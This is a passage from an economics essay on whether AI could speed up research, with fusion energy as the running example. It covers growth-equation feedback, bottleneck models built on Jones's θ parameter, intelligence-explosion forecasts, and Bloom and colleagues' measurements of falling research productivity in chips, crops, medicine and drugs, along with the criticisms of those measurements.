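### When research adds researchers

More capable minds can also count as more research effort, but with human minds this source of growth runs out. In Jones's example, each year of schooling raises a researcher's productivity by 5 percent. Twenty years of schooling then make every researcher about 2.7 times as productive, but the next generation gets the same 20 years, so it is no more productive than the last. For skill to keep growing exponentially, children whose parents had twice the skill of other parents would have to learn twice as much per hour. Jones sees essentially no evidence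 that they do.

AI could remove this limit, because research can improve the researchers themselves or make it cheaper to run more of them. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, work out what would happen to growth in several versions of this case. In a simple version, research effort rises in proportion to A, so that doubling A also doubles the effective number of researchers. Replacing S with A in the equation gives:

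growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, each advance raises the growth rate. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If λ is smaller, the growth rate still falls, but the feedback slows the fall. More generally, if each 1 percent rise in A adds m percent to research effort, the growth rate rises when λ × m is greater than β.

When λ is greater than β, A reaches infinity at a definite date. If growth starts at 10 percent a year and λ exceeds β by 0.5, this happens after 20 years. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type II growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. Infinite technology is presumably impossible, and Jones notes that if there is a best possible technology, the economy would instead reach it in finite time.

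With λ = 1 and the whole-economy β of 3.1, this feedback is too weak to make growth accelerate. But a second kind of feedback could help, because better technology raises output, and some of the extra output can pay for more machines. Jones finds that growth in this model would explode if machines replaced people in both research and ordinary production, however high β is. In their review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude that automating research would speed up such a transformation but might not cause it on its own.

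Growth could also explode before automation is complete. In one of Jones's models, machines do a share a of research tasks, λ is 1 and the population grows at a rate n. The steady growth rate is then n/(β − a). If β is two-thirds and the population grows by 1 percent a year, growth is 1.5 percent with no automation, 3 percent when machines do a third of the tasks and 6 percent when they do half. At two-thirds, there is no longer any steady rate, and growth explodes. Aghion and colleagues get a similar result when machines do only part of the work in both research and production. (Trammell later found a mistake in their proof and supplied a correct one.)

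Jones is cautious about this result because researchers have been automating their work for more than a century, with computers, lasers and other tools, and US growth hasn't risen. Perhaps growth would have fallen without these tools. Or the tasks people still do may limit the gains from automating the others, because doing more of one research task can't easily make up for doing too little of another.

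Past growth rates give some idea of whether the feedback would be strong enough in AI research itself. The condition for steady growth implies that λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort, so λ is greater than β if a technology has improved faster than the effort spent on it has grown. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this test to AI software and estimates that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every six months, which probably outpaces the growth in research effort. If so, progress would accelerate once AI did all the research, although long training runs and limited computing power for experiments would slow it down.

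Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about a 50 percent chance that software feedback alone would sustain acceleration, about 65 percent for feedback through better chip designs, and 80 percent for feedback through chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback between research fields with feedback through the wider economy. In its simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years.

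Fusion research has no such feedback, since progress in fusion doesn't itself add research effort. The extra effort would have to come from AI. If AI doubled the effective research effort in fusion every year, starting from today's level, a target 30 years away at constant effort would take about 4.4 years with λ = 1 and 7 years with λ = 0.5. The value of λ matters less here than in the tenfold example, because effort keeps growing until it makes up for much of the duplication.

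### What the equation leaves out

A weakness of the equation is that it sets no maximum speed for research, even when λ is below 1 and extra researchers are less useful. With a million times today's effort, a research team would reach the 30-year target in 16 minutes if λ = 1, and in only 11 days if λ = 0.5.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. In Trammell's model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would be one such technology,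 since engineers could use it to test many changes at once. A reliable simulator of a whole fusion plant might let fusion researchers do the same.

This makes the effect of AI harder to predict from history. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, we can learn little from past data about the maximum speed. If the technology for working in parallel improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, though later. If it improves more slowly than technology in general, automating research might raise the growth rate without making it accelerate forever. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

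The equation also treats progress as smooth and predictable. That may be reasonable for an economy with thousands of research projects, but a single number for research effort is a poor measure of what a fusion programme gains when a more capable physicist recognizes a dead-end design early.

For fusion, the model's most important simplification is how it measures research effort, S. Bloom and colleagues calculate S from all research spending, including equipment and materials, so ten times the effort means ten times as many lasers, magnets and test stands as well as ten times as many scientists. AI that increased only the thinking tenfold would raise S by less than tenfold. How much less depends on how far better thinking can replace machines and experiments.

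## Bottleneck models: how far unlimited intelligence could speed research

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) breaks research into tasks, which separates thinking from equipment. In this model, even unlimited intelligence may make progress only a few times faster, because the tasks it doesn't improve limit the overall pace.

In this model, a research field consists of many tasks, such as choosing a question, building a prototype, running tests and analysing the results. People can do all of them, and machines can do some. Machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. A team divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible. It gives a task to a machine only if the machine produces more per dollar than a person would.

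Three quantities then determine how much AI speeds up the field: the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks between tasks, written θ (theta). When bottlenecks are strong, AI usually speeds up the field more by taking over a new task, such as running laboratory equipment, than by becoming more productive at one it already does, for example by writing code a thousand times faster.

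### How θ measures bottlenecks

In Jones's model, the pace of progress is a kind of average of the output on all the tasks:

pace of progress = constant × (average of output^θ)^(1/θ)

Different values of θ give different averages. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, both with an output of 1, and then one of them improves:

| Type of average | θ | Result if one task improves 100 times | Result if it improves without limit |
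|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 50.5 | No ceiling |
| Geometric | 0 | 10 | No ceiling |
| Harmonic | −1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 1 | 1 |

With an arithmetic average, doing well at one task makes up for doing poorly at the other, whereas the weaker task mostly determines a harmonic average. Jones considers only values of θ below zero, for which there is always a ceiling. The San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), the transcript of a talk, gives the example of a rocket that has every part except the engine and so can't fly, however good the other parts are.

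Amdahl's law, a rule about the speed of computers, is the harmonic case. A program with two equally long steps can run at most twice as fast, even if one step becomes instant. Likewise, research that is half thinking can go at most twice as fast, which is the ceiling in the table.

### The ceiling on progress

Wages make up about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, and the remaining third or so goes to machines, buildings and materials. Jones asks what would happen if machines became infinitely good at everything this third pays for. With θ at −1, progress would be 2.25 times as fast.

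Most of that gain comes early. At first, a 1 percent improvement in the machines speeds up progress by a third of a percent. This is the model's equivalent of Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence. Machines ten times as good would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, and machines a hundred times as good would make it twice as fast. Further improvement, however large, could raise that only to 2.25 times.

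Amdahl's law alone would allow a speed-up of only 1.5 times here. The rest of the speed-up comes from moving money between tasks. A task with output r and cost per unit c adds a delay of 1/r to the project and costs c × r. An extra dollar spent on it reduces the delay by 1/(c × r²). If the team has divided its budget well, an extra dollar reduces the delay by the same amount whichever task it is spent on, so c × r² is the same for every task. The cost of each task, c × r, is then proportional to its delay, 1/r.

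So tasks that take a share s of the spending also cause a share s of the delay. Making them perfect and free removes that delay, which multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − s). The team can also spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks and do 1/(1 − s) times as much of each, which multiplies the pace by the same amount again:

greatest possible speed-up = 1/(1 − s)² = (1 − s)^(−2)

When s is one-third, this gives 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. But if money can't buy more of what the team lacks, perhaps because the only suitable machine already runs day and night, the ceiling is just 1/(1 − s).

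AI can't replace everything in the non-wage third of the budget, because some of it pays for buildings, electricity and particle accelerators. If AI performs half of the tasks in that third, s falls to one-sixth and the ceiling falls to 1.44.

The ceiling rises quickly when AI also takes over work from people. Suppose machines are perfect at all their current tasks and at 25 percent of the tasks that people do now. Human work took up two-thirds of the budget, and people still do three-quarters of it, so the remaining bottleneck is half the original spending and the ceiling is 4. If AI takes over 90 percent of human tasks, the bottleneck shrinks to one-fifteenth of the original spending, and the ceiling is 225.

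The figure of 225 assumes that the buildings and instruments also become perfect. If half of the third of the budget that doesn't go to wages does not improve, the same formula gives a ceiling of about 18 times. Even if AI took over every human task, that sixth of the budget would limit the speed-up to 36 times. For a field that depends on large machines, these lower figures are probably a better guide.

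Automation also helps less when the machines are mediocre. If machines do half of all tasks for a third of the money, automating the other half with equally capable machines would speed up progress only by a factor of 2.25.

Jones uses these results to work out what a tenfold speed-up would require. With θ at −1 and the same starting figures, AI would have to take over roughly half of the research tasks humans do now, even if there were millions of genius-level AIs. If it took over 60 percent, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now. If it took over 80 percent, they would have to become about 10 times as productive.

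*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar distinction to model research on AI itself. Better technology both lets each computer do more research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. In Jones's formula, halving that share quadruples the ceiling if everything else is already perfect. This suggests that forecasters should pay more attention to which tasks people still have to do than to how far AI surpasses them at the others.

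### An invented fusion budget

The following budget is an invention that shows how the formula works. It isn't an estimate of what any real fusion programme spends.

| Type of work | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Thinking, including theory, simulation, design and analysis | 30 percent |
| Building machines | 40 percent |
| Running machines | 20 percent |
| Testing materials | 10 percent |

If thinking became perfect and free while the other work stayed the same, the ceiling at θ = −1 would be 1/0.7², or about 2. A fusion plant that was 30 years away at constant effort would be nearly 15 years away. If thinking took up 90 percent of the budget, the ceiling would be 100 and the wait would shrink to less than four months. That wait is implausibly short because this model, like the growth equation, has no minimum construction time.

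For other values of θ below zero, the ceiling is (1 − s) to the power of (1 − θ)/θ. The results vary a great deal:

| θ | Ceiling if thinking is 30 percent of cost | Ceiling if thinking is 90 percent of cost |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 8.5 times | 1,000,000 times |
| −0.5 | 2.9 times | 1,000 times |
| −1 | 2.0 times | 100 times |
| −∞ | 1.4 times | 10 times |

If research is mostly physical work, we can therefore expect a modest speed-up for almost any θ in this table, but if it is mostly thinking, any forecast requires a quite precise value of θ.

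These figures assume that better thinking doesn't make the other work cheaper, which Yudkowsky and Soares dispute. If perfect designs also let engineers build equally useful machines for a quarter of the price, building would count for 20 percent instead of 40, because in the model at θ = −1 a task's weight is proportional to the square root of its unit cost. The bottlenecks would then add up to 50 percent, and the ceiling would rise from 2 to 4. If running machines and testing materials also became four times cheaper, the ceiling would rise to about 8. Once thinking was already excellent, making experiments cheaper would speed up this programme more than improving the thinking further.

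### Evidence that θ is close to −1

The main measurement comes from the teams behind scientific papers and patents. Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019) scored each person by citations and compared team members' scores with the impact of their joint work. The less-cited members predicted a team's impact better than the more-cited ones did, and the impact was typically close to the harmonic average of the individual scores. Across hundreds of fields, θ appeared to be below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1.

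This is good evidence that a brilliant scientist can't fully make up for a weak collaborator, but much weaker evidence about how well thinking can replace equipment, because the study varied the people on a team and not their equipment. People also tend to work with others whose citation records resemble their own, so the data probably include few teams as lopsided as one with superhuman analysis and ordinary experiments.

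Jones's second piece of evidence is the history of computers. Data analysis is a large part of economists' work, and they can now run a statistical analysis of a million observations in seconds, which would take a lifetime by hand. Yet economics doesn't seem to have advanced dramatically faster since statistical software arrived, although Jones concedes that this is hard to measure. Similarly, telescopes have extended human sight almost without limit, but astronomers still struggle to explain dark matter.

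Progress in economics might have slowed without computers. Better tools may also have created new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's discussion of particle physics, where computers transformed important tasks but people still do a large share of the research.

Even without these complications, the history of computers can't give a precise estimate of θ. In the San Francisco Fed talk, Jones says that the number of calculations a dollar buys has risen by a factor of about 10¹⁷ in 50 years. If calculation took up 5 percent of economists' budgets at the start, this gain would have made progress about 7 times as fast with a θ of 0, but only 1.4 times as fast with a θ of −0.2 and 1.1 times as fast with a θ of −1. The lack of a dramatic acceleration counts against a θ of 0, but it barely distinguishes −0.2 from −1. For a field with a large share of thinking, the maximum speedup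 would be enormous at −0.2 and much lower at −1.

### Reasons the ceiling could be higher

Some forecasters don't assume a ceiling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies thinking by physical inputs, which corresponds to a θ of 0. It gives thinking a weight of 0.7, based on the share of US research spending that goes to labour. If none of the extra effort is duplicated, a thousand times as much thinking makes research about 126 times as fast, and a million times as much makes it nearly 16,000 times as fast. With the same 70 percent share and a θ of −1, the speed-up could never exceed a factor of 11.

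Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) accepts that there may be a ceiling but argues that economists' estimates of θ put it too low. The paper is about AI research, where the main worry is that progress will stall without more computing power for experiments. Its version of the model gives thinking and computing equal weight and keeps the amount of computing fixed. Economists' estimates of θ for labour and equipment in the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which in this model would limit AI progress to between about 2 and 100 times today's speed. Forethought finds a limit below 10 times today's speed implausible and thinks θ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

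One of its arguments is that short-run estimates are misleading. If a factory doubles its workforce, the workers have to share the same machines, so output rises little in the first year. Over time, managers can find production methods that suit a larger workforce. Charles Jones suggested this as a reason θ looks close to 0 over long periods, even though it is clearly negative over short ones. Forethought adds that fast-thinking AIs could reorganize AI research in days or weeks.

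The argument applies to fusion too, but the reorganization would take longer. Researchers with almost unlimited analysis might want more sensors, smaller test devices or machines that engineers can modify quickly, and someone would have to build them. They might also choose a different type of reactor, such as a stellarator, which becomes more attractive because greater intelligence would help with designing its coils, although manufacturing them would still be hard.

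Forethought also objects to applying the estimates to much larger changes than anyone has observed. The ratio of labour to equipment typically varies by a factor of about two in the data, while AI could increase the amount of thinking by many orders of magnitude. There is little evidence that the formula holds at that scale. This is a serious reason not to take a figure such as 225 literally, but it doesn't show that the true ceiling is higher, because bottlenecks could just as well be worse outside the range of the data.

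Another objection is that existing estimates describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them more capable or faster. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster their field would move if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they are about researchers' ability rather than their number.

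Some of Forethought's other arguments depend on features of AI research that fusion lacks or only partly shares. When AI software becomes twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments of a given kind on the same computers. A better theory of plasma can make each run of a tokamak more informative, but it doesn't double the number of runs. Forethought also says that factories, the source of many of the economic estimates, have no clear equivalent of running smaller experiments. Fusion is somewhere between AI research and factories, since researchers can test some ideas on small devices or in simulations but need large machines for others.

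Forethought also points out that a field may have several routes to its goal and need only one to work. If one route depends on expensive experiments, researchers with abundant intelligence can pick another. This helps fusion only if at least one route needs much less physical work than the rest. Every current design still requires building and testing a machine.

Even Forethought thinks bottlenecks could slow progress. It gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI software will improve at least 100,000-fold within a year without any new hardware.

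### What data could settle

Researchers could measure how easily thinking replaces other inputs in a particular field, though early attempts show how difficult this is. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If computing and researchers replace each other easily, the companies should have responded by buying far more computing per employee.

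In their basic model, a 1 percent fall in the relative price of computing went with a 2.58 percent rise in computing per employee. Computing and employees therefore replace each other easily, and θ is about 0.6, at which there is no ceiling. Their alternative model counts how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest AI systems. In that model, the estimate equivalent to 2.58 was about zero, so extra thinking would achieve nothing without more experiments.

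The same 27 yearly observations support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research computing was always one-third of its training computing. If this ratio changed much over the years, both estimates could be wrong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the findings inconclusive. Fusion researchers are similarly unsure how much they can learn about a power plant from a small, cheap device.

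Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the teams' progress. It would be cheaper to vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, and cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The survey might not distinguish the values of θ that people disagree about. If researchers and computing have equal weight, doubling only the researchers makes progress 1.33 times as fast when θ is −1, 1.40 times when it is −0.2 and 1.41 times when it is 0, and no manager could reliably tell these speeds apart. With a hundred times as many researchers, progress would be about 2, 6 and 10 times as fast. An experiment with very large changes in AI labour would therefore be far more informative.

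Jones proposes dividing a research project into its component tasks and measuring how well AI does each one, and at what cost. PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine learning papers, breaks that work into 8,316 tasks. The best system Jones reported on in 2025 managed 21 percent of the replication work. Such a benchmark can show how many tasks AI can take over, but its overall score may exaggerate the benefit. Most benchmarks use an arithmetic average, so an AI that gets 98 percent of the answers right looks nearly perfect, even though errors in the other 2 percent might make a rocket fail.

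Delays that money can't shorten need to be measured separately. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that there is no direct evidence on how far such delays would limit AI research, where a single training run can take three months or more. Fusion engineers could record which delays a second machine would eliminate and which would last just as long, such as waiting for a material to age under bombardment.

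None of these measurements would show how much a mind far more capable than any person's could save by choosing different experiments. Laboratories could start to find out by giving each new generation of AI the same machine time and counting the runs it needs to solve comparable problems.

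## Measured research productivity in chips, crops, medicine and whole economies

The best-known estimates of β come from Bloom and colleagues, who compared research effort with its results in computer chips, crops, medicine, individual companies and the whole US economy. In nearly every case effort rose several-fold while the rate of progress stayed about the same or fell. Critics have disputed the units, the data and the causes of this decline in research productivity. Most of the measured decline holds up against the objections to the units and data, but its causes are much less clear.

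### Eighteen times the research for the same progress in chips

The chip calculation starts with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment and divided the total by the average income of American men with a college degree. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, they counted only a share of the spending, based on how many of their patents concerned semiconductors.

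Effort rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Growth in chip density stayed the same, so research productivity fell 18-fold:

annual fall in research productivity = ln(18) / 43 years = 6.7 percent

The increase was slightly more than 18-fold, which makes the fall 6.8 percent a year. At that rate, research productivity halves about every ten years. Dividing the fall by the growth rate of chip density gives β:

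β = 6.8 / 35 = about 0.2

This is a small β. Each doubling of chip density raised the research effort needed for the next doubling by only about 15 percent, but these increases compounded over more than 20 doublings.

We can also use β to estimate what the extra effort achieved. With λ = 1 and research effort held at its 1971 level, the growth equation gives chips in 2014 about a thousand times as dense as in 1971, instead of about three million times. The industry actually reached a thousandfold increase in about 1991, so without growth in effort it would have taken 43 years instead of 20.

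The size of the fall in chip research productivity depends on which research the measure includes. Counting only the semiconductor share of every company's research gives an 8-fold fall. A broader measure, with less weight on conglomerates and makers of memory chips, gives 26-fold. Counting only Intel's research gives 347-fold, but that figure mostly reflects how small Intel was in 1971, when it did 0.4 percent of the industry's research. Measuring fusion research productivity from one successful start-up would create the same problem.

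### Crops, diseases, companies and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues compared American yields per acre with public and private research on each crop. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 percent a year. Between 1969 and 2009, research on better corn seed rose 23-fold, and its productivity fell even more, 52-fold, because yield growth also slowed. If research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, research on corn rose 5-fold and its productivity fell 12-fold. Cotton is an exception, because its research productivity rose by 1.3 percent a year when crop protection is included.

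Medicine needs a different measure, since life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady number of years per decade and not by a steady percentage. For each disease, the measure is:

years of life saved = share of deaths due to the disease × average years lost per death × percentage fall in its death rate

Research spending by disease is hard to find, so Bloom and colleagues used the number of scientific publications to measure research effort. For cancer as a whole, research productivity fell by a factor of 1.2 between 1975 and 2006 if all publications are counted, and by a factor of 4.8 if only publications on clinical trials are. For heart disease between 1968 and 2011, the factors were 5.3 and 25.3. These are the weakest estimates, because scientists may have started to publish more papers for the same amount of research. If λ is 0.75 instead of 1, the small decline for cancer based on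 all publications becomes a small rise.

Research productivity in a young field can apparently rise for a while before it falls. In cancer research, it rose until the mid-1980s. The years of life saved per 100,000 people for each clinical-trial publication then fell from more than eight to just over one by 2006.

Bloom and colleagues checked whether these cases were typical by using sales growth to measure results at American companies listed on the stock market. Among 469 companies followed over three decades, research effort rose about 4-fold and research productivity fell about 9-fold. Sales can grow for many reasons besides new ideas, and the sample left out decades in which a company's sales shrank. Productivity still falls 8-fold when those decades are included with growth set to 1 percent. In US census data on manufacturers, they could count scientists directly instead of dividing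 spending by a wage, and productivity fell by 6 percent a year.

For the whole US economy, the measure of results is growth in total factor productivity. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, and slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two. Research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

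The 2017 working paper gives these estimates, in which the crop figures include research on crop protection:

| What is growing | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8 percent | 0.2 |
| Company sales | Three decades | −11.1 percent | 1.1 |
| US total factor productivity | 1930–2015 | −5.3 percent | 3.4 |
| Wheat yield | 1969–2009 | −3.3 percent | 3.7 |
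| Soybean yield | 1969–2009 | −4.4 percent | 3.8 |
| Corn yield | 1969–2009 | −6.2 percent | 4.5 |
| Cotton yield | 1969–2009 | +1.3 percent | −0.9 |

The published estimate of β for the whole economy is a little lower, at 3.1. It falls further if college graduates' wages understate how fast the cost of research talent has risen, which is possible because the average graduate may become less able as more people go to college. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) therefore repeats the calculation with wages growing one percentage point faster each year, which gives a β of 2.5. Using income per person instead of wages gives 2.6. In both cases β for chips stays at 0.2.

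Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the smaller β because chip density grew more than 20 times as fast as total factor productivity. Demand for better chips was so strong that companies kept expanding their research even as it became less productive.

These values can't be applied directly to fusion, because β depends on what is measured. For example, the number of transistors along one edge of a chip grows half as fast as the number on its whole surface, so using the edge count would give a β of 0.4 for the same history and the same research. A β for fusion would likewise depend on whether it described temperature, the triple product or the cost of electricity.

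### New medicines

Drug development is the best-known case of falling research productivity outside chips. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues reported in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called the trend "Eroom's law", which is Moore's law spelled backwards, and proposed four main causes:

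- A new drug has to improve on all the good ones that doctors can already prescribe, many of them now cheap.
- Regulators accept less risk than they used to.
- Companies tend to add people and money to projects without getting much in return.
- Companies have put too much faith in basic biology and in screening huge numbers of molecules, which may predict success in patients less well than older methods did.

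Only the last of these is mainly about how researchers look for drugs, and better thinking might help with it directly. Drugs developed by a much more intelligent chemist would still have to compete with existing ones and satisfy the regulator.

Bloom and colleagues divide spending by wages, which usually rise faster than prices, so they find a gentler decline. Research effort by American drug companies rose 9-fold from 1970 to 2014. The number of new drugs per unit of effort had fallen 11-fold by 2007, but it more than doubled over the next seven years, so the decline from 1970 to 2014 was only 5-fold. The Food and Drug Administration approved 55 new drugs in 2023 and 50 in 2024, but research spending has grown too, so the approvals alone don't show whether productivity has kept rising.

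These counts give a minor drug the same weight as a major one, though only two or three of the new drugs in a typical year become commercial successes. Bloom and colleagues also mention research suggesting that drug companies increasingly repeat one another's failed projects. Such duplication, which λ describes, could occur even if good drugs were no harder to find, and companies could reduce it by sharing their failures.

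### Percentage gains and fixed steps

The most fundamental criticism is about units. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that the chip data give the opposite result if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage. Chips gained over a million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971, while research effort grew 18-fold, so by this measure research became about 64,000 times more productive.

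Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom's team changes units from case to case. Life expectancy and crop yields both rose in roughly straight lines, but the team measured gains in life expectancy in years and gains in crop yields in percentages. If one chooses units so that progress always looks steady, the result depends only on how much research effort has grown. Guzey and colleagues show that under another plausible choice, in which each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last, medical research would be 1.2 times as productive in 2006 as in 1975.

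In a reply that Guzey's team published with the essay, Bloom and his co-authors agree that ideas have no natural unit. They chose to measure progress in percentages because living standards in countries like the United States have grown exponentially for more than a century. They add that if even linear progress takes exponentially growing research, exponential progress must be getting harder.

Measuring research productivity in absolute rather than percentage terms changes the direction of the trend only when β in the growth equation is between 0 and 1. Chips have a β of 0.2, so chip research became less productive in percentage terms but more productive in absolute terms. For corn, soybeans, wheat and the whole economy, β is well above 1, and research became less productive by either measure. Guzey's objection reverses the result for chips, the most famous example, but not for most of the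 others.

For someone who wants to reach a particular density, the unit makes no difference, because the total research needed is the same either way.

In *Additive Growth* (2022), the economist Thomas Philippon finds that the total factor productivity of whole economies grows by a steady amount each year, not a steady percentage, across countries and periods. This amount has changed only a few times, in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. According to the newspaper column *Here's the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth*, an exponential curve Philippon fitted to US data for 1947 to 1983 matched the data for 1983 to 2019 very poorly, whereas a straight line fitted the whole period closely.

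More recently, *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) supports this by comparing the two models with Bayesian statistics, which update an initial degree of belief as data come in. The US data favor the additive model even when it is initially considered unlikely. Professional forecasts and data from other countries also fit the additive model and not the exponential one.

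An economy that starts at 100 and adds 2 every year grows by 2 percent in the first year but by only 1 percent once it reaches 200, even though the yearly gain is the same. It reaches 300 after 100 years, compared with about 55 years at a constant 2 percent. If technology normally advances this way, a falling percentage growth rate doesn't mean that progress is failing. Philippon's model suggests that US productivity growth has been stable.

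But if the yearly addition has stayed the same since about 1930, the United States now puts roughly 23 times as much research into each addition. Research productivity has therefore fallen roughly 23-fold when measured by fixed additions, compared with 41-fold when measured by percentage growth. Philippon's finding changes how we should describe the slowdown and what we should expect in the long run, but it leaves most of the fall unexplained.

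### Possible errors in the measurements

Guzey and colleagues argue that economists should never use total factor productivity as a measure of innovation. Total factor productivity in the United States fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16 percent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970. Neither country was losing technology. Recessions, regulation and poor use of workers and capital also affect the figure.

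The measure also misses products that people value but don't pay for. Wikipedia largely replaced printed encyclopedias, which removed their sales from the economic statistics and added almost nothing. Few researchers are trying to raise total factor productivity, so it may be unfair to judge them by it.

These are good reasons to distrust the figure for any one country or decade, but they are less convincing as an explanation of the long decline. Bloom and colleagues argue in the published version that research effort in their cases typically grows by 5 to 7 percent a year, which means it doubles every 10 to 15 years. For research productivity to have stayed constant, the true growth rate would have had to double just as often. The trend would look much the same if statisticians had missed a full percentage point of growth every year. To cancel the decline in the US figures, growth in the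 2000s would have had to be 41 times what the statistics show, and free websites can't plausibly account for that.

Chip density also misses some improvements, since engineers worked on energy use and cost too. Bloom and colleagues checked this by measuring results with total factor productivity in the semiconductor industry instead. By that measure, research productivity fell between 5-fold and 13-fold from 1975 to 2011, depending on which research they counted.

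The count of chip researchers is probably the most doubtful part. Guzey and colleagues show how a few assumptions could reverse the result:

1. Counting only semiconductor research reduces the rise in effort from 18-fold to 8-fold.
2. If half of that research is now for other products, such as solar cells and sensors, the rise is 4-fold.
3. If the industry's typical researcher has slipped from the top 0.25 percent in ability to the top 0.75 percent because the most gifted people now go into software, each one might produce a quarter as many ideas. Effective effort then hasn't risen at all.
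4. If large, old companies make it twice as hard to turn an idea into a product, finding the ideas themselves has become twice as easy.

Guzey's team don't believe this conclusion. They consider it extremely unlikely that effort stayed constant, and they aim to show how uncertain the 18-fold figure is. Bloom and his co-authors ask in reply whether anyone really thinks as many equally able researchers worked on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005.

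The first two adjustments seem reasonable, and they would lower β from 0.2 to about 0.1. The adjustment for old companies offers a possible explanation for falling productivity but doesn't correct its measurement. The adjustment for talent partly repeats one already built into the spending figures, though Guzey's team doubt that pay follows ability closely enough for that one to work. If, as the talent adjustment assumes, a drop of half a percentage point in the ability ranking cuts a researcher's output to a quarter, then research depends heavily on intelligence, and much abler minds could speed it up enormously.

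Timing is another possible source of error. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, criticize Bloom's team for dividing each year's growth by the number of researchers that year. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that can take decades to raise productivity and that gradually loses value, as when pests become resistant to a pesticide.

A delay between research and its results distorts the trend in measured productivity only if the growth rate of effort has changed. If effort always grows by 5 percent a year and results arrive 20 years later, dividing by today's effort understates research productivity by a factor of 2.7 in every year, but the rate of decline is still correct. If the growth of effort has recently sped up, the decline looks too steep. The loss of old knowledge may matter more. As yields rise, farmers have more to lose, and a growing share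 of research may go into protecting past gains, work that is valuable but doesn't show up as growth.

### More patents, less growth

Studies from 2025 and 2026 divide the path from research to growth into two stages. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) measures how many patents American companies get from their research, and then how much the companies grow as their patents increase. On average, patents per unit of research have risen. Companies whose patents grow faster still see faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship has stayed fairly steady over four decades. However, the growth that remains after allowing for patents has declined.

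If patents are a good measure of ideas, this contradicts the usual reading of Bloom's results. Researchers would be as good at finding ideas as ever, and growth would have slowed for some other reason. But companies may have begun to patent smaller advances or to file more patents for legal protection, which would raise the count without any more discovery. Fort and colleagues partly address this problem in an earlier version of the paper, where they use 46 years of data on American companies and find little evidence of a long-run decline in high-quality patents.

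The Asterisk essay *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas might instead be harder to sell. If this is true of fusion, a working design could still take many years to attract customers and investors, however quickly researchers found it.

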